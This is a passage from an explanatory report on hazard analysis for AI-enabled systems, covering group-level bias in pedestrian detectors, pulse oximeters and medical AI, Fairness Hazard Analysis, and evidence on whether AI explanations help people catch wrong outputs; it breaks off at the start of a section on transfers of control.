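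A control diagram can also hide differences in power. The entry "Patient can complain" looks the same in the triage table whether or not the hospital listens. One ethicist interviewed warned that any proxies an analyst chose for social phenomena would be inadequate. The ombudsman's staff objected similarly to the Avola map, where the only human connection they could see was between citizen and caseworker. They cared more about how a decision affected the citizen than about how the system worked.

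Dobbe accepts that these methods will always "redraw, solidify, and impose power relationships". He does not think this is necessarily bad if analysts make it explicit and use it to strengthen the people who need protection. In the triage example, the team could treat the patient's lack of commands as a design fault and give patients the right to a second assessment, which the hospital would have to carry out.

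Some objections concern whether a system should exist at all. Rismani and colleagues say that STPA could make gender-classification software only marginally safer, and would not settle whether anyone should automate that task. Dobbe is more hopeful that writing down safety constraints can help people recognise when not to use AI. This could work only if the team is allowed to reach that conclusion.

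### Ranking the results

An STPA can leave a team with a long list of causes and little guidance on where to start. PHASE suggests that analysts can usually find two to five causes for each unsafe control action. At that rate, the 33 unsafe control actions in the sepsis case would have between 66 and 165 causes. The guide tells teams to prioritize the causes and turn them into safety requirements, but how to do so is outside its scope.

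Teams could add scores for severity and likelihood, as in FMECA. But likelihood scores would be guesses for some social harms because, according to one researcher in the interviews, nobody knows whether the probability is 10% or 90%.

Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) rate hazards in words instead of numbers in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*. Their method adapts preliminary hazard analysis, a simpler technique than STPA. Analysts agree on each hazard's likelihood and impact, with impact ranging from "none" for a justified difference in treatment to "critical" for systemic unfairness. The researchers applied the method to recruitment at an industrial machinery company and a public higher-education institution, and found hazards in up to 27% of the steps and other elements of the process. Staff confirmed that the hazards were relevant and thought most of the remedies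 appropriate, though some would be hard to put into practice.

A team building a new kind of system has less experience to draw on than recruiters, who repeat the same steps often enough to judge how likely a problem is. Instead of relying on likelihood, the team could start with any cause that could lead to death or serious injury, then address causes that recur across several unsafe control actions. In the Avola study, for example, collecting error rates would help the city spot repeated mistakes, and publishing them would help the ombudsman and the campaigners.

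## Biased outputs as hazards

Detecting bias from error rates requires calculating them separately for each group. The fictional triage model met its overall error limit even though it underestimated the urgency of too many patients who spoke little English. Researchers have measured similar gaps in accuracy between groups for pulse oximeters, pedestrian detectors and software that reads X-rays.

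### What counts as bias

*Bias* is a systematic difference across groups of people in the errors a system makes about them or in how it treats them. A group can be any set of people a team can describe, such as children, patients with darker skin or road workers in reflective clothing.

*Random error* favours no group. A detector that misses one adult in a hundred and one child in a hundred is imperfect but unbiased. Averaging many measurements reduces random error but not bias. Engineers also use "bias" to mean an instrument's average error, such as when scales read 2 kg too high for everyone. That error becomes a bias between groups only if it is larger for some groups than for others.

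Calling a difference *unfair* is a moral judgement. A car's pedestrian detector may miss people seen from the side more often than people facing the car. This systematic difference is a hazard, but few would call it unfair, because everyone is side-on to a car at times. A welfare program that wrongly refuses a third of applicants from every group is unfair without being biased.

*Justified differentiation* is a deliberate difference in treatment for a reason that people can state and defend. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) describes traffic signals that use a camera to recognise vulnerable pedestrians and give them longer to cross. In 10,000 simulations, the signals cut by 71.4% the rate at which pedestrians were still in the road when the lights changed, and added time in only 12.1% of crossing cycles. This policy could still be biased if the camera recognised wheelchair users less reliably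 than people with walking sticks, because wheelchair users would then get the extra time less often.

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a safety target allows a detector to miss 1.5% of pedestrians, and tests give these invented results:

| Group | Share of people | Miss rate | Misses per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 1% | 950 |
| Smaller group | 5% | 8% | 400 |
| Everyone | 100% | 1.35% | 1,350 |

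As with the triage model, the overall figure meets the limit. But the smaller group makes up 5% of the population and 30% of the people missed, so its members face about six times the average risk and eight times the majority's.

A target for the average also steers effort towards the majority. Halving the majority's miss rate would prevent 475 misses, while halving the smaller group's would prevent 200. A team could therefore greatly improve the average without making the smaller group any safer.

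A better requirement would be that, for every group on an agreed list, tests must show with 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than 1.5% of people in that group. Limiting only the gap between groups would not be enough, because a detector that missed 8% of people in every group would have no gap.

This requirement is hard to test for small groups. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about 50 from the smaller group, and the detector would miss about four of them. Four misses in 50 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 2% to 19%.

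Even if the detector missed nobody, the team would need to test it on about 200 people from the group to rule out a miss rate above 1.5%. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% meets the requirement, but it has only a 13% chance of missing nobody among 200 people. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the team would need more than 3,000 people from the group. With random sampling, they would have to test over 60,000 people to find that many.

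In practice, the team should deliberately recruit more people from small groups. Merging small groups would increase the sample size but could hide differences between them. If the team still has too few people from a group, it should record that group's miss rate as unknown and perhaps limit the vehicle's speed where members of that group are likely to be.

Very large datasets cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports Cohen's h, which measures the size of a difference regardless of the number of people. For two miss rates *p* and *q*, it is 2 × (arcsin √*p* − arcsin √*q*). For miss rates of 8% and 1%, h is about 0.37, well below the 0.6 highlighted as high impact in one of the paper's tables. A safety team should also look at the ratio, since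 an eightfold difference in risk matters even when h is modest.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Oximeters can be biased even without AI. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, an experiment on pigs, found that skin pigment makes the red-light signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen.

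The best recent measurements come from England, where the National Health Service supplied oximeters to covid patients at home. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five of those models on 903 intensive-care patients. They compared 11,018 readings with blood samples taken at the same time, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of inferring it from ethnicity. At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

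The scheme told patients to seek help if the reading was 94% or lower. When a patient's true level was 92% or less, a reading above 94% would have given false reassurance. Depending on the model, this happened 7.6% to 62.2% of the time on dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% of the time on light skin. The rate on dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times the rate on light skin.

An invented example shows how such a small shift can have such a large effect. Two patients both have a true level of 92%, and the oximeter's readings vary equally for both:

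| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in points | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Random error (standard deviation) | 2 | 2 |
| Combined error (root mean square) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Chance of a reading above 94% | 8% | 27% |

The international standard for oximeters relies on the combined error. Its calculation squares each error, which removes the difference between readings that are too high and readings that are too low. In the English study, the combined error showed no consistent pattern by skin tone, mainly because most of it was random error. The standard also requires readings from only ten people and doesn't mention their skin tone.

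The oximeters gave fewer false alarms for patients with darker skin, so Martin and colleagues reject the simple view that the devices work worse for these patients. A team that asked only whether the device was less accurate for one group could miss the danger. The requirement has to specify the error that leads to harm, in this case a normal-looking reading from a patient who is short of oxygen.

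These results come from critically ill patients, whose poor circulation may have worsened the bias, so the figures could differ for people at home. The results also don't cover the oximeters that hospitals use.

Regulators have been slow to require better tests. Sleep Review reports an analysis which found that only 25% of the US regulator FDA's clearance summaries for oximeters since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour. The FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), is stricter and recommends testing at least 150 people with varied skin tones. It would still accept a difference of 1.5 points at the oxygen levels in the English study, as large as any that Martin and colleagues found.

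Designers may be able to remove the cause of skin-tone bias in pulse oximeters. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, attribute the bias to light sources that emit a mix of wavelengths, and propose single-wavelength sources instead. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study, found almost no difference by skin tone with a laser prototype, which is not yet approved for clinical use.

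### Pedestrian detection

Since at least 2019, audits have found that pedestrian detectors do worse on children than on adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on four sets of street images. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Only 591 of the 20,115 people labelled by age were children, so the overall miss rate works out at 24.3%, barely above the rate for adults.

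Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults because children take up less of the image. This would explain the difference but not justify it, and it gives engineers a specific problem to work on.

Other differences depended on the conditions. By day the detectors missed men and women about equally often, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. The gap between children and adults also widened at night, though the only dataset made up entirely of night images had just 68 children. Miss rates did not differ significantly by skin tone on average, and the three detectors with a significant difference missed light-skinned people more often. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a study that found less precise detection of darker-skinned people in low light. A team therefore can't assume it knows which group a detector will miss more often.

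Khoshkdahan and colleagues grouped 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities by posture. The eight detectors they tested tended to miss people more often when they were side-on or had their legs together. Missing people who are side-on is especially dangerous because they are often crossing the road. At the same confidence setting, ALFNet missed 44% of pedestrians and Cascade R-CNN missed 8%. Cascade R-CNN also had the smallest differences between groups, so choosing it would reduce both the average risk and the bias.

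Both studies tested research models on single images. A car's cameras capture each person in many successive images, and the car may have other sensors, so these miss rates overstate how often it would fail to detect someone altogether.

Track tests of complete cars come closer to real use. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, describes tests of automatic braking in three 2023 models. The cars approached a dummy at 25 mph in the dark, with varying street lighting. When the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing, the Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 did not slow down at all. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every test except one in which the dummy wore the strips.

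The reason is unclear. The institute's standard tests could not have revealed the problem because their dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The result also complicates the factory vehicle analysis, which treated the worker in dark overalls as the one at risk. A colleague in reflective strips might be in more danger, and finding out would require a test with both kinds of clothing.

A car can also detect everyone equally well and still treat them differently. Some researchers want language models to make driving decisions because they have learned a lot of everyday knowledge. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model describe images of real street scenes in which someone was about to cross. They checked and edited the descriptions by hand, kept 3,157, and then changed only what each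 one said about that person.

In tests by Yoldas and colleagues, Qwen-3, a small model, chose to stop in 92% of scenes when the description gave no gender, in 61% when the pedestrian was a woman, and in 10% when the pedestrian was "paralysed". Llama-3.1 almost always stopped, but its rate fell to 95% for paralysed pedestrians. Most differences for GPT-4o, a much larger but now dated model, were not statistically significant. The researchers did not test a deployed vehicle, and a car's software does not have to pass such descriptions to a model. Still, the results give designers a reason to withhold personal details irrelevant to whether to stop.

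### Medical AI

A chest X-ray study from October 2026 shows why accuracy is a poor measure of safety. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 images. The model was right on 87% of them but caught only 47% of the enlarged hearts. Most images showed no enlargement, so the model could score well by usually answering no.

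The researchers first compared groups defined by recorded details such as age, sex, race and other illnesses, and found that accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. Accuracy for Black patients was 83%, which was below average, but the model caught a larger share of their enlarged hearts (60%) and gave more false alarms. With 1,164 images of Black patients, the margin of error on that 60% was six percentage points, compared with two for the whole test set.

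The researchers then used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups based on how the X-ray model and a second model represented them. Accuracy in these groups ranged from 61% to 92%. In one group, which contained many men with a high body mass index, the model was 89% accurate but detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. A hospital that checked only accuracy would have thought the model worked better than average for these patients.

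This search can find groups that nobody thought to list, but it has two weaknesses. The algorithm used the X-ray model's predictions, so some groups partly reflect those predictions. In the group with 61% accuracy, the model had classified almost every heart as enlarged. Doctors could use that finding to decide when to distrust a positive result, but not to identify in advance which patients were at risk. Some other groups had no clear description, which makes it hard to write a requirement for them or to find more such patients to test.

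Demographic details are also often missing. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI medical devices, which found that patients' race or ethnicity was reported for fewer than 4% of devices and age groups for fewer than 19%.

### Fairness Hazard Analysis

These measurements require a working system, but hazard analysis should start earlier. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) includes discriminatory service among the losses in an STPA and uses a language model to suggest hazards. For an app that recommends walking trails, the language model helped to produce 1,159 hazards, which the researchers then merged into 50.

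Fairness Hazard Analysis (FHA), the method that Broccia and colleagues tried out on recruitment, is more selective. It has four steps:

1. **Define the system.** The team draws the process, including who takes part, what information they exchange and where they make decisions.
2. **Identify hazards.** At each step, the team asks how unfair treatment could arise from people, rules, software or a combination of them.
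3. **Assess the hazards.** For each one, the team records the consequences, the later decisions it could affect, its impact and its likelihood.
4. **Plan remedies.** The team links each change in the process to the hazard it should prevent, detect or compensate for.

One hazard in the study was that tired reviewers might judge the last applications differently from the first. The proposed remedies included spreading the work over several sessions and shuffling the applications. Reviewers would still get tired after shuffling, but a bias against, say, people who apply late would become random error that could affect anyone.

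The third step combines impact and likelihood in this matrix:

| Likelihood | Impact: none | Impact: low | Impact: moderate | Impact: high | Impact: critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | None | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Possible | None | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Likely | None | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Systemic | None | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

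"Systemic" means that the hazard is built into the structure, rules or operation of the process and will recur until someone corrects it. High and critical impact lead to the same result in three of the matrix's four rows and differ only when the hazard is "possible", so a long argument over which to choose would usually not change the result.

The team records justified differentiation in the table with an impact of "none", which means it carries no risk and needs no remedy, however often it happens. At the machinery company, the human resources director argued that if a job requires an extrovert, anyone who isn't an extrovert is unqualified. Writing such reasons down lets other people challenge them. But a rating of "none" removes the entry from further work, so the person who wants the requirement should not be the only one to approve the rating. The team should also review the rating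 if the job changes.

### How researchers evaluated FHA

Broccia and colleagues first presented FHA to two focus groups of six academics each, using an invented hiring process in which an AI system ranks candidates. The participants found FHA clear and liked that it covered people as well as software. They asked for better guidance on rating hazards.

Two researchers then applied FHA to the real recruitment processes of two organisations. They found 15 hazards at the machinery company, affecting about 27% of the elements in its process, and 14 at the higher-education institution, affecting about 17%. Working separately, both identified 7 of the 15 hazards and 6 of the 14. They discussed the others and kept them all. One analyst alone would have found either 9 or 13 of the company's hazards, so it seems worth having at least two analysts.

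Staff corrected some of the results. At the higher-education institution, they rejected the claim that nobody was responsible for overseeing recruitment and pointed out informal cases missing from the diagram. At the company, the director called the hazard that a CV's layout could sway reviewers "super realistic", but rejected the proposed remedy, a standard application form, as too impersonal.

Only three staff members took part across the two organisations, and no job applicants did. One of the two researchers had led the development of the method. Nobody put the remedies into practice to see whether hiring became fairer.

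Recruitment is also not safety-critical, and nobody has tested whether FHA works for systems that are. A hiring panel can reconsider its decision the next day, but nobody can undo the harm when a car fails to brake for a child. FHA could probably help a team analyse how people collect training data or set test limits for a pedestrian detector, since these are also organisational processes with several decision points. It doesn't measure miss rates, so the team would also have to test the detector on each group of pedestrians.

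### Are the ratings too subjective?

One focus-group participant objected that rating a hazard's likelihood and impact is subjective. Broccia and colleagues agree, and say they did not write detailed guidelines for the ratings or test their reliability. They also proposed remedies for every hazard, whatever its rating, so the study provides no evidence that the ratings help a team decide which hazards to address first.

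The risk rating for the detector that misses 8% of a smaller group depends on how a team interprets likelihood. One team could call the likelihood "systemic" because the difference in miss rates is built into the model, which, with a high impact, makes the risk critical. Another team might rate the likelihood that the difference injures someone on a given journey, call it "rare", and arrive at a medium risk. Teams need to agree on which likelihood they are rating before they compare results.

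Engineers also use judgement to rate the severity of physical accidents, so subjectivity alone is not a reason to stop rating biased outputs. In safety-critical systems, a team can replace some of the guesswork with measurements, such as how often an oximeter misses low oxygen on dark skin. The team cannot measure how much worse it is for a danger to fall mainly on one group, and people in that group may rate this differently from the developers.

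Broccia and colleagues have analysts discuss their ratings until they agree, which could hide their initial differences. One of the hazards they found at the higher-education institution was that senior or forceful members might dominate a selection committee. Their remedy was to have each member record a judgement before the discussion. A team using FHA could also have each analyst record ratings before discussing them, and keep those ratings so that later readers can see where people disagreed.

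## Missing and misleading explanations as hazards

The nurse in the fictional emergency department sees the rank the model gives each patient, but not the reason for it. If the model ranks a seriously ill woman too low because her notes are short, a line on the screen reading "based on one recorded symptom" might prompt the nurse to fetch an interpreter. Without that line, the nurse may accept the rank. This is an *explanation failure*, which occurs when someone who needs to understand an AI output gets no explanation, or one that is late, unintelligible or false.

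### Who needs to understand what, and by when

An explanation, as Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger define it in *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), is information that contributes to a particular kind of person's understanding of something, in a given context and for a given goal. The same text can therefore succeed for one person and fail for another. If the woman comes to harm, at least three people need to understand her rank:

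| Person | What they need to understand | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Triage nurse | Whether this rank deserves a second look | Seconds, while the woman is at the desk |
| The woman | Why she waited, and what she can challenge | Days, in time to complain |
| Investigator | What produced the rank, and what would have prevented it | Months, from records that the hospital kept at the time |

An explanation that lets engineers recreate a failure may not tell them how to fix it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that crashes on a track with numbered obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, so an investigator might blame obstacle 3. Removing only that obstacle would not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it.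 One way to prevent it is to remove both 1 and 3, although those two obstacles alone would not cause the crash.

### Guide words for an explanation

A team can treat "tell the nurse why the model chose this rank" as a function and run a HAZOP on it:

| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| NONE | The screen shows only the rank | The nurse has no hint that the notes are thin, and accepts a dangerous rank |
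| LATE | The reasons appear after she has sent the woman to the waiting room | She has moved on to the next patient and does not reopen the decision |
| TOO MUCH | The screen lists 40 factors | She stops reading them, including the one that would have alerted her |
| WRONG | The screen cites a normal temperature, which the model barely used | She checks the temperature, finds it normal and trusts the rank |
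| DIFFERENT FOR SIMILAR CASES | Two patients with the same symptoms and readings get different reasons | She cannot learn when the model is unreliable, and a patient may suspect unfairness |

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a similar use of guide words to test whether a decision-maker understands an AI system. The decision-maker has 90 minutes to find unrecorded weaknesses in the system, using words such as PARTIAL, WRONG LEVEL and DEFERRED.

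PARTIAL would be a useful addition to the table. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists seven kinds of bad explanation, with examples from credit scoring. In the example of a "cherry-picked" explanation, a bank tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller request. This is true, but the bank leaves out that she would also have got it if she were a man. A team using WRONG might find nothing to record, because every statement in the explanation is correct.

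DIFFERENT also needs careful interpretation. Martens and colleagues describe SHAP, a common method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output. Some versions use random sampling, so running one twice on the same case can produce different lists of "important" inputs. A decision can also have several good explanations, so a difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that either explanation is false.

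### The argument that opacity is a hazard

A component is *opaque* if the people who rely on it cannot tell how it reaches its outputs. The usual argument for treating opacity as a hazard runs as follows:

1. People must catch an AI system's wrong outputs before they cause harm.
2. People cannot do this without understanding the outputs.
3. Explanations supply that understanding.
4. An opaque component that comes without explanations is therefore dangerous.

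*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) supports the second premise. It sets four conditions for a person to reduce a system's risks: "epistemic access" (knowing what to do and when), the power to intervene, self-control and suitable intentions. Even a perfect explanation would meet only the first.

The first premise assumes that somebody is able to act. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that the operator of an opaque but fully human-controlled system can usually restrain it or switch it off when it behaves unpredictably. This may not be possible with an autonomous system. If a self-driving car brakes too late, an explanation will not help the passenger, though it may help the engineers afterwards.

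The second premise is too strong, since the nurse can catch a wrong rank by looking at the patient. Understanding matters most when people have no other way to check an output. The third premise is empirical, and researchers have tested it many times.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each participant judged 16 listings with advice from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the model's explanations. Explanations led people to follow correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time compared with 69.9% without them, but did not help them override wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

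Overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 65% because people agreed more often with a model that was usually right. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this and conclude that the explanations worked. People who always agreed with the model would have scored 75% and caught none of its errors.

The same experiment tested a more detailed display, which gave separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. With this display, participants overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, against 41.9%). They took agreement between the two verdicts as proof that the model was right, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the model was no more accurate when the verdicts agreed.

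Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, made checking harder. They gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. Each of five groups had 25 people, who earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
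|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but in their figures the full reasoning raised overall accuracy just as much, to 60.4%. A safety team should still prefer the two-sided explanation because it led people to accept the fewest wrong answers. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so its advantage over no explanation is about seven judgements and may be due to chance.

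Professionals seem to be misled too. In a US experiment, clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases with the help of AI. According to Healthcare Dive, a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations recovered 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verifying AI instead of explaining it, cites the remaining loss of 9.1 points among the 457 clinicians. That loss is evidence that the explanations were a poor safeguard, but not that they did harm, because accuracy was no better without them.

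*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared ways of explaining an AI diagnosis to physicians. The physicians trusted about half of the AI's false diagnoses. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the model, led to the most false diagnoses. But physicians would have made some of these mistakes without the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians made the same mistake as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see its wrong suggestion, and in 19 of 47 when they could not. Without a comparison group, researchers would attribute all 29 mistakes to the AI.

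Reviews of clinical studies report mixed effects from explanations. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test with 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and to only 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% got worse.

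The risk of being misled also depends on the user's experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations misled people without AI experience into accepting a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group most. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, links over-reliance to reassuring explanations and to time pressure, and a triage nurse could face both.

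Some explanations expose mistakes. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched software agents manage simulated traffic on a display that marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant. They noticed that one agent treated a plane as a concern because it was catching up with another at 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing". The sessions were informal and had no comparison group, but they suggest why this display worked better than a heatmap. It showed a reason that the controllers knew how to judge. The line "based on one recorded symptom" would work the same way, since the nurse can ask the patient about other symptoms.

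The third premise is therefore false as a general claim. Explanations often make people more willing to agree with the system, but help them catch errors only in some designs and for some users.

### An explanation as a safeguard

An explanation rarely causes the wrong output. It affects whether anyone notices, so a team should usually list it as a safeguard, and in an FMEA it changes the detection score. The factory vehicle's vision failure scored 315. Suppose the vehicle's supervisor gets one of two displays (the changed detection scores are illustrative):

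| Display | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| An accurate outline of the space the vehicle believes is clear | 9 | 5 | 3 | 135 |
| A persuasive but false message that all sensors confirm a clear path | 9 | 5 | 9 | 405 |

The product is three times as high with the false message as with the accurate outline, though the vehicle misreads its surroundings equally often in both cases. The false message is also worse than showing nothing, because it gives the supervisor a reason to stop looking.

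Before lowering the detection score because it has added an explanation, a team should show users outputs it knows to be wrong and count how many they catch. The used-car results would leave the score unchanged. Asking users whether they like an explanation is no substitute for this test, because in the exam experiment, people rated the one-sided argument helpful more often than any other explanation (83% of the time), and it led them to accept the most wrong answers.

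The team should also test what happens when the explanation fails. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons given for insulin doses in ten cases without telling the clinicians. A similar test with the vehicle would show whether supervisors notice a false outline.

An explanation may also depend on the component it is supposed to check. If the vehicle's camera mistakes a reflective floor for open space, a message based on the same camera will confirm the error. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, finds explanations used in safety cases alongside runtime monitoring and human review. It seems right to use them this way, as one piece of evidence among several.

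### What safety standards ask for

In 2021 engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries named explainability as one of seven main challenges in certifying machine learning, in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, by Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, set out what this requires of self-driving cars. They drew on four publications:

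- AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on assuring the safety of machine learning
- ISO 26262, on malfunctions in road vehicles
- ISO 21448, on hazards that arise when the vehicle works as intended
- ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles

They derived 19 criteria from these, covering seven stages from hazard identification to incident investigation. They then asked whether each of six kinds of explanation could meet each criterion even in principle, scoring 2 for yes, 1 for partly and 0 for no.

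At the hazard identification stage, an explanation has to trace a chain from a triggering condition to dangerous behaviour, measure the size of the effect, allow for other causes and list the triggering conditions. Even an accurate SHAP ranking cannot supply the chain. Suppose it rains mostly at dusk in the test data. Rain may rank high because it is associated with missed pedestrians, even if darkness causes the misses. A *structural causal model*, a diagram of causes and effects with numbers attached, is meant to show what would happen if the rain stopped and nothing else changed.

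Causal models scored 8 out of 8 at this stage, and the best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of 62.5%. The gap was 50% for both managing data and investigating incidents. At the other four stages, including testing and monitoring in use, at least one non-causal method matched or outscored them.

An explanation of the right type can still be false. Priyadershi and colleagues tested three of the methods on an NVIDIA driving system, using 1,996 real driving clips that they altered in seven ways, such as by adding fog or darkness. All seven alterations affected the car's planned path, but at the strictest statistical setting the causal model detected only three. They correctly identified the cause of a failure from its later effects 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always guessed the most common cause. In one case a change in brightness sent the planned path 32 metres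 off course, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth.

The scoring also depends on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues take "cause" in a strict statistical sense and accept that other readings would favour causal methods less. They did the scoring themselves, and they all work for NVIDIA. They are more convincing when they argue that a team should check what kind of evidence a clause requires before choosing a popular explanation tool. They would still allow SHAP for suggesting causes to investigate.

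### A robot in a nuclear waste store

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes building explanations into a robot from the start. Its example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste and measures radiation near the drums. A component that follows explicit logical rules makes the main decisions and receives all the information in the system, so it can report which belief triggered which plan. Learned components handle only narrower tasks, such as recognising objects.

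The rover answers two kinds of question. An operator might ask why it went to waypoint C instead of B, and learn that its sensors had reported an obstacle on the way to B. A nuclear inspector might ask why it can't go to a certain point beside a drum. The rover tests the instruction internally, without moving, and reports the safety rule that blocks it. The inspector can ask this before the rover enters the store. Luckcuck and colleagues also suggest giving less detail in an emergency, when the operator has less time to read.

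This design handles the guide word WRONG well for decisions, because the explanation comes from the rules the rover followed. It protects less against errors in perception. If the vision software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the rover will give an accurate explanation of a bad decision. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator an image of the supposed obstacle to check.

The paper's stated aim is for workers and regulators to trust the robot, but the experiments suggest the aim should be to help people distrust it at the right moments. The design is a proposal that nobody had built when the paper was written.

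### Can testing justify an opaque component?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) discusses the argument that if this was justified, it can also be justified to rely on a dependable but opaque AI system. *Beyond transparency* (2025) develops this idea into computational reliabilism, a theory that people may believe an algorithm's output if there is good evidence that the algorithm is reliable. Such evidence can come from how people specified, coded, used and maintained the algorithm.

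*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers, found that they work safely with tools that are not always dependable. They know from experience, and from each other, where the tools fail and how to work around it. Similar knowledge about a triage model, such as its error rate for patients who speak little English, could help the nurse more than a list of the factors behind its output.

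Opponents reply that opacity can hide errors that testing missed. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2025) reports this worry and also suggests that preferring a highly accurate opaque system to a less accurate but interpretable one may itself harm patients. Testing has limits because conditions change and some groups are too small to measure, and retraining can make operators' knowledge of a tool out of date. But these are reasons for more testing and for monitoring in use as much as for explanations, which have a poor record of revealing such errors to users. Where safety is the only concern, strong test results and monitoring can justify an opaque component, provided the tests cover the conditions and people it will encounter.

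A system that refuses someone treatment or a benefit raises concerns beyond safety. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* adds that medicine involves relations between people as well as cures, and that the workings of a black box arguably cannot count as reasons, because nobody can follow or evaluate them. Telling a patient that the model is right 95% of the time does not show whether it was right about her, or give her anything to dispute.

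The hospital may owe her something other than an account of the model. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and an accurate answer to one may not answer the other. The hospital could meet its obligation by having a clinician reassess her case and give reasons she can challenge, even if the model stays opaque.

Requiring developers to write the explanations is less promising. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports an experiment in which developers had to follow a policy when writing explanations for end users. None of the explanations fully complied, and some required expertise in machine learning or medicine to understand. A team should therefore list "a patient cannot find out why she was refused, or contest it" as a separate loss, so that the analysis still covers it when the system's accuracy is good.

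## Unsafe transfers of control between people and AI

An explanation only helps people who have the time and authority to act on it, and whether they do depends on who is in charge when something goes wrong. A *transfer of control* is a change in who or what is in charge of a task, or in how much an AI system may do without approval. A transfer can be dangerous even when every component works.

### Kinds of transfer

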